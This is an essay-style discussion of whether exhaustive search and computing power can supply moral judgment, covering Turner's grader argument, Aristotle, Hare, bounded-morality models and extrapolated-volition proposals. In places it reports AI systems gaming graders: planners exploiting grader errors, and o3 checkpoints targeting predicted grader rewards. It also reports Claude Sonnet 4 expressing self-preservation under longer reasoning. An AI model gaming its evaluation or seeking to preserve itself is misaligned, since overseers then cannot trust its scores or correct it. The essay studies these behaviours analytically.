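A designer could add the hypothesis that officials sometimes act against their own values. This helps, but the same budgets fit both officials who don't care about water and officials who care but neglect it. To tell them apart, the machine needs other evidence, such as what the officials say when the taps run dry, and sound assumptions about how to interpret it. Inverse reward design is still better than taking the score literally, especially early on, while the machine is unsure and people can correct it.

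### Agents that don't try to please a grader

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that all attempts to build a safe grader for an unrestricted search start from a bad design. In this design, a planner proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the machine's only aim is to find the plan with the highest score. The planner therefore benefits from any mistake it can cause the grader to make. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an equally intelligent planner. The problem seemed just as bad for simple goals such as planting flowers, which suggested to Turner that it came from the design rather than from the complexity of human values.

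Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. As he gets cleverer, he learns more about her judgment, including that she likes the gym teacher and gives higher ratings to plans that include him. Eventually he finds a string of meaningless scribbles that would somehow make her give a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The other child wants to work hard. He notices that talking with his friends about video games will distract him in class, so he walks away and asks somebody about the mathematics homework.

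The second child also makes and compares plans. But his values affect which plans he thinks of, and he has no reason to look for scribbles that would fool his mother or himself. Turner accepts that somebody else could still trick him. The objection doesn't apply to comparing a few plans and choosing the one that seems best. It also doesn't apply to using grades to train a machine, as long as the machine doesn't make high grades its goal.

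Critics replied that the designer still has to give the second child his values, and that this can go wrong in the same way. Suppose people train a machine to make diamonds but accidentally reward it for showing them pictures of diamonds. It may come to value the pictures and use all its intelligence to produce them. The machine isn't exploiting an error from its own point of view, but to its designers the result looks much the same as if it had fooled a grader. Similarly, a child who came to value difficult work instead of learning might take harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Considering only a few plans also doesn't help if a powerful process selected those plans for the wrong thing.

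Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. People love their mothers for decades without an exactly correct definition of love, and a small flaw in a value may affect only a few decisions, but in an exhaustive search a single badly overrated plan can ruin the result. The critics agreed about values, but pointed out that a grader needn't be perfect either if the planner can't find its mistakes.

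Turner is right about unrestricted search against a learned grader, since the siren worlds and KataGo's weakness show how such a search can find errors that ordinary use never reveals. But removing the grader doesn't make the agent's values correct, as the critics point out. The remaining dispute is whether small errors in those values stay small as the agent becomes more capable.

Researchers could test this by training two agents on the same slightly faulty human judgments. One would choose plans by consulting a model of the judge, while the other would plan using whatever values it had acquired in training. The researchers would then let both agents consider more and more plans and measure the true value of the results. If Turner is right, only the first agent's results will get much worse. If both agents' results get worse at a similar rate, the critics' view looks better.

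The experiment works only if training produces an agent of the second kind. Højmark and colleagues' work on o3 gives reason to doubt that it will, because later versions in that training run focused more on what they predicted the grader would reward.

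## Judgment, calculation and the ideal reasoner

As the first child in Turner's example gets cleverer, he gets better at earning high ratings from his mother but not at his schoolwork. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes cleverness, the ability to find and carry out the steps that lead to any given goal, from practical wisdom, which the child lacks. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, a good goal and a clear view of the situation.

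### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Suppose a man wants his elderly aunt's house. He works out which relatives she trusts, when she is most tired, and what to tell her about her will, and he gets the house. His planning contains no mistakes. Aristotle says a clever bad man like this has in one sense deliberated correctly, but has "got for himself a great evil". Aristotle doesn't count this as deliberating well, because deliberating well means reaching something good.

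In the expected-utility rule, cleverness is the ability to maximize whatever scoring function U the searcher has. More computing power makes a searcher cleverer but does not change U. Aristotle also says that bad character prevents people from seeing the right goal, so only good people can be practically wise.

Practical wisdom also requires knowledge of particular cases. Someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, is less useful in a kitchen than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Aristotle thought this was why young people can be good mathematicians but not practically wise, since knowledge of particulars takes years of experience. A person has to see what kind of case this is, much as one sees that a figure is a triangle. For example, everyone in the family with the ageing father may know that loneliness is bad for old people, but a daughter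 has to visit him to notice that he has started laying the table for two.

A machine could have much of this second ingredient. Language models have learned from more descriptions of particular cases than anyone could read, and some pick out morally relevant features about as well as the public does. These models may also judge relevance without exceptionless rules, as Horgan and Timmons say people do. What the daughter saw is data that a machine with a camera in the kitchen might also have had.

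The right goal is harder to supply, and Aristotle's account gives a designer little help. He complains that telling people to follow the right rule is true but unclear, like telling a patient to take whatever medicine a doctor would prescribe. His own answer is that the right rule accords with practical wisdom. This may help someone who knows a wise person to consult, but nobody could turn it into a scoring function.

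### Deciding, choosing and reckoning

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions, and he was astounded when others hailed it as a step toward automated therapy. His 1976 book distinguishes deciding from choosing. As Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarizes it, deciding is a computation that someone can eventually program, while choosing comes from judgment, which also involves things like emotions.

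In a passage quoted by Berry (2024) in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum allows that computers might reach correct decisions in court cases or psychiatry, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody knew how to make computers wise.

This objection applies even if exhaustive search finds the best action. Suppose a judge and a program both choose a three-year sentence. The defendant can ask the judge for reasons, dispute them, and hold the judge responsible. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes Weizenbaum's worry that nobody is responsible for a machine's decision and that there is no basis for challenging it. That is a good reason to keep people in charge of sentencing, but it concerns who should decide rather than what good judgment is. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*,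 complained that Weizenbaum had described the defects of calculation in detail without explaining what judgment is.

In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith uses "reckoning" for the calculation that computers excel at, and "judgment" for deliberation that is grounded in ethical commitment and suited to the situation. In his 2019 *Scientific American* article, "What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence," he argues that faster processors, more data and better algorithms would not turn reckoning into judgment. He writes that if he seemed to see his coffee cup leap two inches into the air, he would suspect that he had blinked or that somebody had jostled the desk rather than believe it, because he holds his perceptions accountable to a world in which cups don't leap. He also thinks that a system with judgment must have something at stake and must care whether it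 is right. A babysitter who has let something terrible happen can't excuse it by saying "I did everything you said," because no instructions can cover everything that matters.

The coffee cup is a weak example for this purpose. Suppose a machine assigns one chance in 10²⁰ to a cup leaping by itself and one in a thousand to someone jostling the desk. If both would produce the same image, the jostled desk is 10¹⁷ times as likely by Bayes' rule. So some of what Cantwell Smith calls judgment is reckoning with a sensible prior. The babysitter is a better example, since it shows why someone following instructions must care about their purpose. It is less clear that this person must also be vulnerable, since a doctor with nothing to lose can still judge a case well.

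Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that Cantwell Smith's conception is highly idealized. She argues that it might be a suitable standard for genuine intelligence and still not help us decide when to use AI. This seems right, because the practical alternative to a machine is usually a tired, overworked official rather than an ideal reasoner.

### A standard is not a procedure

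A consequentialist can agree that people shouldn't go through life adding up consequences. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics who call the theory impractical confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. A theory can be correct as an account of rightness and still be hopeless as a decision procedure. Similarly, the best investment is the one that earns the most, but "buy whatever will earn the most" is useless advice.

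*Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality* (Railton, 1984) uses the example of a tennis player to explain how someone can meet a standard by not aiming at it. The player is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. After a professional tells him to think less about his results and more about the game, he plays better and comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake. He still wants to win, since he would have dropped the new approach if it had made him play worse.

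Railton's moral example is Juan, who looks after his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks why he doesn't help needier people instead, Juan answers that close relationships are among the best things that happen to people, and that they would fall apart if everyone kept asking who had the greatest need. He doesn't usually act in order to do what is right, but he would live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible.

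Some of the reasons for separating the standard from the procedure are that people calculate slowly and make mistakes. These might not apply to a machine with unlimited computing power. But Juan's reason would still apply, because Linda responds to the kind of person he is. Similarly, a neighbour may lend you her car only if she trusts you to bring it back by six whatever comes up. If she knows that at six you will recalculate whether returning it is for the best, she may not lend it, however good you are at the calculation. A perfect calculator could take this into account beforehand and bind itself to a rule, but at six it would then be following the rule instead of searching.

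Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, agrees that consequentialists should recommend a procedure dominated by rules, but finds this division problematic because it gives those rules no role in what makes an act right. Someone could follow the recommended procedure exactly and still act wrongly. Rule-consequentialism avoids this by judging acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences.

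Exhaustive search is a decision procedure, so its failures don't refute consequentialism. Even if consequentialism is true, a machine may still decide badly when it ranks every action by whatever score it happens to have.

### Hare's archangel

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare described a being that could use the standard of right action as its procedure for deciding what to do. *R.M. Hare*, a profile of the philosopher, quotes his description of an archangel with "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge, and no human weaknesses". In a new situation, the archangel sees all the features and the results of every possible action. It then finds a principle it could accept whichever person's place it had to occupy. Hare argued that this amounts to satisfying everyone's preferences as far as possible, so the archangel applies the utilitarian principle directly and needs no rules of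 thumb.

People need moral principles because they lack time and knowledge, and because they easily persuade themselves that a convenient lie is an exception. Hare therefore recognized two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, which they have learned to feel strongly about. At the critical level, they think as much like the archangel as they can, to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them.

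In a lecture published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Hare considers a father who plans to take his children on a picnic, but then a friend arrives and wants to see the colleges. The father concludes that, all things considered, he ought to go with the friend, yet he still feels that he ought to take the children. The two-level view explains this feeling: he decides what to do by critical thinking, but the principle about the children still applies, and someone who felt no regret would probably be a worse father.

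Hare's archangel resembles the exhaustive-search argument's ideal machine, but unlimited computing power could give a machine only one of the archangel's three advantages, its powers of thought. Knowledge also needs data, and freedom from human weaknesses includes impartiality, which concerns what the archangel cares about. Without that freedom, the archangel would know exactly how everyone felt and use this to get its way, like the nephew who wanted the house. The archangel therefore shows that a being with the right goal, full knowledge and enough power of thought could do without rules, but not that the power of thought would provide the goal.

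Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3.3, “Ideals”* reports an objection from R. M. Hare's son John, also a philosopher. He argues that much moral thinking concerns ideals about how to live, and that even the impartial archangel's method can't determine which ideals to adopt. For example, if a community is divided between people who prize ambition and people who prize contentment, the archangel can find the policy that satisfies most of their existing preferences, but this doesn't determine which group has the better ideal.

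### Moral theories as ways of saving effort

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, extend Herbert Simon's work on how people decide with limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate, and treat the main ethical theories as different shortcuts. They describe a moral situation as a network of people or groups who affect one another. A reasoner with a limited budget has to choose a breadth, *b* (how many groups and connections to keep separate), and a depth, *H* (how many steps ahead to look). In their simplest model, the two must satisfy

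αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

where B is the budget, α and β are costs, and *p* is at least 1. If *p* is 1 and the first term is small, keeping track of twice as many things halves how far ahead the reasoner can look.

They illustrate this with an online network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or sanction the connector too. Sanctions reduce polarization immediately but cause resentment, which spreads slowly and reaches everybody if the connector feels it. The table gives the value of each policy, with values closer to zero being better.

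| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead makes the wrong choice. So does one who looks ahead forever but treats the extremists and the connector as a single group, because that rules out sanctioning only the extremists.

In this view, act utilitarians use their limited effort to consider many people, and add up the effects on them in a simple way. Contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably object to an action, consider few people but follow the effects on them a long way. Deontologists reduce the effort needed by ruling out options before comparing the rest, and virtue ethicists rely on habits trained beforehand. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures, and suggest that people with the same values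 may disagree because they limit their effort in different ways.

That probably explains some disagreements. But if the theories were only shortcuts, they would all agree given an unlimited budget, and some wouldn't. Suppose one policy gives two people 10 and 0 units of welfare, and another gives them 4 each. Adding up welfare favours the first policy, by 10 to 8. Contractualism, which Kanwal and colleagues model as maximizing the welfare of whoever does worst, favours the second, by 4 to 0. More calculation wouldn't resolve this disagreement. The model also assumes that the reasoner already knows the true value of each state and how the network behaves, which are the second and third premises of the exhaustive-search argument.

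### Acts that are wrong despite the total

People who think the children must keep their promise to their father, even if he would be a little better off in a home, reject the fourth premise of the exhaustive-search argument.

One reply is to build the constraint into the score. Kanwal and colleagues do this for deontology by giving any plan that breaks a rule a score of minus infinity, so that it ranks below every permitted plan. They note that the set of permitted plans shrinks as the reasoner considers more people and looks further ahead, and may end up empty. If the son has also promised his wife that his father will never live with them, every plan may break some promise. All the plans then score minus infinity, so a plan that breaks a minor promise ranks no higher than one that breaks a serious promise.

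Uncertainty makes this worse. If breaking a rule is worth minus infinity, any action with the slightest chance of breaking one has an expected value of minus infinity. A machine that considers every computable world will give every action some such chance, so all its options will tie.

A designer could instead permit any action whose chance of breaking a rule is below some threshold. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006 that this fails when risks add up across actions. If the threshold is 1%, a hundred separate actions with a risk of 0.9% each would all be permitted, but together they would have a 60% chance of breaking the rule at least once. A large finite penalty avoids both problems. If breaking the promise costs 1,000 units, small risks count for little and some broken promises are worse than others. But the system would then break the promise for any benefit above 1,000 units.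 Many people who believe in constraints would accept this, since they think it right to break a promise to prevent a disaster, but someone still has to decide how large the penalty should be.

The score must also depend on whose promise is broken. Suppose the son and his two sisters each made the promise separately, and if he breaks his now, both sisters will be able to keep theirs. If the score counts all broken promises equally, breaking his gets the better score, because one promise is broken instead of two. But someone who thinks that promises bind would say that he has to keep his own. The designer can fix this by scoring outcomes differently for each person and each time. Scoring by time also keeps him from breaking one promise today to avoid breaking two next year.

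With enough adjustments of this kind, nearly any moral view can be restated as maximizing a score, which philosophers call consequentializing. This saves the fourth premise but moves all the difficulty to the third, because the scoring function now has to contain the whole theory of promises, rights and exceptions.

### Options that no single number can rank

A score also assumes that, for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equal. Suppose the family is choosing between moving the father to a good care home and keeping him in his own house with a visiting carer. The care home offers company and safety, while the house offers independence and his own garden. After long thought, they judge that neither is better. Then someone offers to install a stairlift in the house.

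1. The house with a stairlift is better than the house without one.
2. The care home and the house without a stairlift are such that neither is better. If every option has a single score, their scores must be equal.
3. So the house with the stairlift must score higher than the care home.

But the family may reasonably feel that a stairlift doesn't settle the question. If they are right, their judgments can't be represented by giving each option a single number. Philosophers including Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have used arguments of this form to show that one option can be neither better nor worse than another, nor exactly equal to it.

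One reply is that one of the options is better but the family can't tell which. Railton's version of consequentialism fits this reply. He holds that happiness, knowledge, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty, among other things, are good in themselves. Each could have a weight, and the right act would be the one that adds most to the weighted total. But he doesn't supply the weights, and he calls any list of such goods tentative. It is hard to say what further fact about the father would show that his garden is worth exactly 1.3 times his safety.

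If the goods have no exact weights, a machine can try many reasonable sets of weights and discard an option only when another beats it under all of them. This is a sensible use of computing power, but it returns a shortlist instead of a single best option. The machine also has to remember its earlier choices. Otherwise, by swapping each option for one that isn't worse, it could go from the house with the stairlift to the care home, then to the house without the stairlift, which is plainly worse than the option it started with.

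### Using the power to reflect

A defender of unlimited computing power can accept every objection so far and propose that the machine work out what a person would value after learning and thinking for as long as it took, instead of listing actions. This is the strongest reply to the difficulties with the third premise, and the idea is older than any computer that could carry it out.

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once. It has no personal interests or feelings toward particular people, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. The observer doesn't apply a formula, so the proposal doesn't require a written theory of value, but it does require a definition of "normal" and an account of which reactions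 count as approval. Richard Brandt soon objected that two observers who fit this description might react differently. For example, a stern observer and a lenient one might know everything about a thief and still disagree about punishment. An observer with no feelings for particular people might also undervalue what Juan feels for Linda.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, proposed in 2004, starts from actual people instead. An AI would try to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew more, he would want box B.

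Most cases are less simple, and a designer would first have to decide whose wishes count, since infants, future people and animals all have a claim. The designer would also have to choose the order in which to improve people, because someone who becomes more patient before learning history might end up with different values from someone who learns history first. A third question is how to combine wishes. Suppose the extrapolated wishes of three equal groups rank a town's priorities differently: schools, roads, water; roads, water, schools; and water, schools, roads. Then two-thirds prefer schools to roads, two-thirds prefer roads to water, and two-thirds prefer water to schools, so majority preference does not produce a ranking.

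Under the proposal, the AI would leave a matter alone if the wishes didn't agree, which is a fairly safe way to fail. It would be worse if the AI found agreement on something that people today would consider horrible. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person it came from. A large distance might mean that people had learned a great deal, or that the extrapolation had gone wrong.

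Paul Christiano's 2012 proposal, a formal version of what Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, is the most precise of these ideas. It defines the scoring function in three steps:

1. Collect a large amount of data about one person's brain, and use it to pick out a mathematical model of how that person would think and respond.
2. Describe an imaginary setting in which the modelled person has an extremely powerful computer and as much time as they want.
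3. Define U as whatever scoring function the person eventually writes down.

The person could spend a million years on moral philosophy, consult simulated colleagues, and work out how to find people and their interests in an unfamiliar model of physics. A machine with unlimited computing power could run this whole process. An ordinary AI could reason about the result without running it, much as one can know that an enormous number is even without writing it out. It could infer quite early that the person wouldn't choose a U that favours killing everybody.

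The designer still has to choose the person, the data, the setting, the question to ask, and how to derive a model from the data. For that last step, Christiano preferred simple programs that fit the data, and his later worry about malign programs applies here. A program could match every recording of the brain and then output a U that serves somebody else.

The modelled person could also go wrong. If they had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of adopting some mad idea they could never escape, they would have a 37% chance of staying sane for 10,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of staying sane for 100,000 years. They could protect themselves by running a thousand copies and comparing the results, which would catch errors that arose separately in the copies but not a prejudice they all started with. If they used their computer to search for the most convincing moral argument, they would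 face the problem of siren worlds, because the most convincing possible argument need not be sound.

These proposals improve on writing U by hand, because a designer who can't describe a good life may still recognize a thoughtful person and a decent setting for thinking. They also use the computing power in a way that resembles what people mean by judgment. But before the reflection begins, the designer has to judge which ways of changing one's mind count as learning and which as corruption.

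### Longer reasoning in language models

Nobody can carry out a million years of reflection, but developers can let a language model reason for longer before it answers. The results on moral questions are mixed. In Reblitz-Richardson's tests, reasoning before acting brought a model's actions closer to its own judgments in some scenarios, but in others it did not lead the model to protect people who were absent.

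MoReBench, a test that Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, grades a model's reasoning as well as its conclusion. Experts listed the considerations that a good answer should include or avoid for each of 1,000 moral scenarios. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, programming and science reliably predicted how well it did. This is some evidence that moral reasoning does not automatically come with general reasoning ability, though models released after 2025 may differ.

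In another 2025 experiment, Samway and colleagues gave models more than 600 versions of the trolley problem, in which saving some people means letting others die. The models tended to appeal to duties when they reasoned before answering, but appealed more to consequences when they explained an answer they had already given. So a longer explanation may not record the considerations that led to the choice. Gema and colleagues found in the same year that extra reasoning can also strengthen tendencies that developers don't want. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more often expressed a wish to preserve itself when it reasoned for longer.

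All these experiments judge whether a moral answer is better by experts' criteria, the model's own earlier judgments, or what developers hope to see. Lean can check whether a proof is valid after a model has reasoned longer about it, but when the model reasons its way to a moral view that its graders reject, they can't tell from the score whether the view is mistaken or reflects something they missed.
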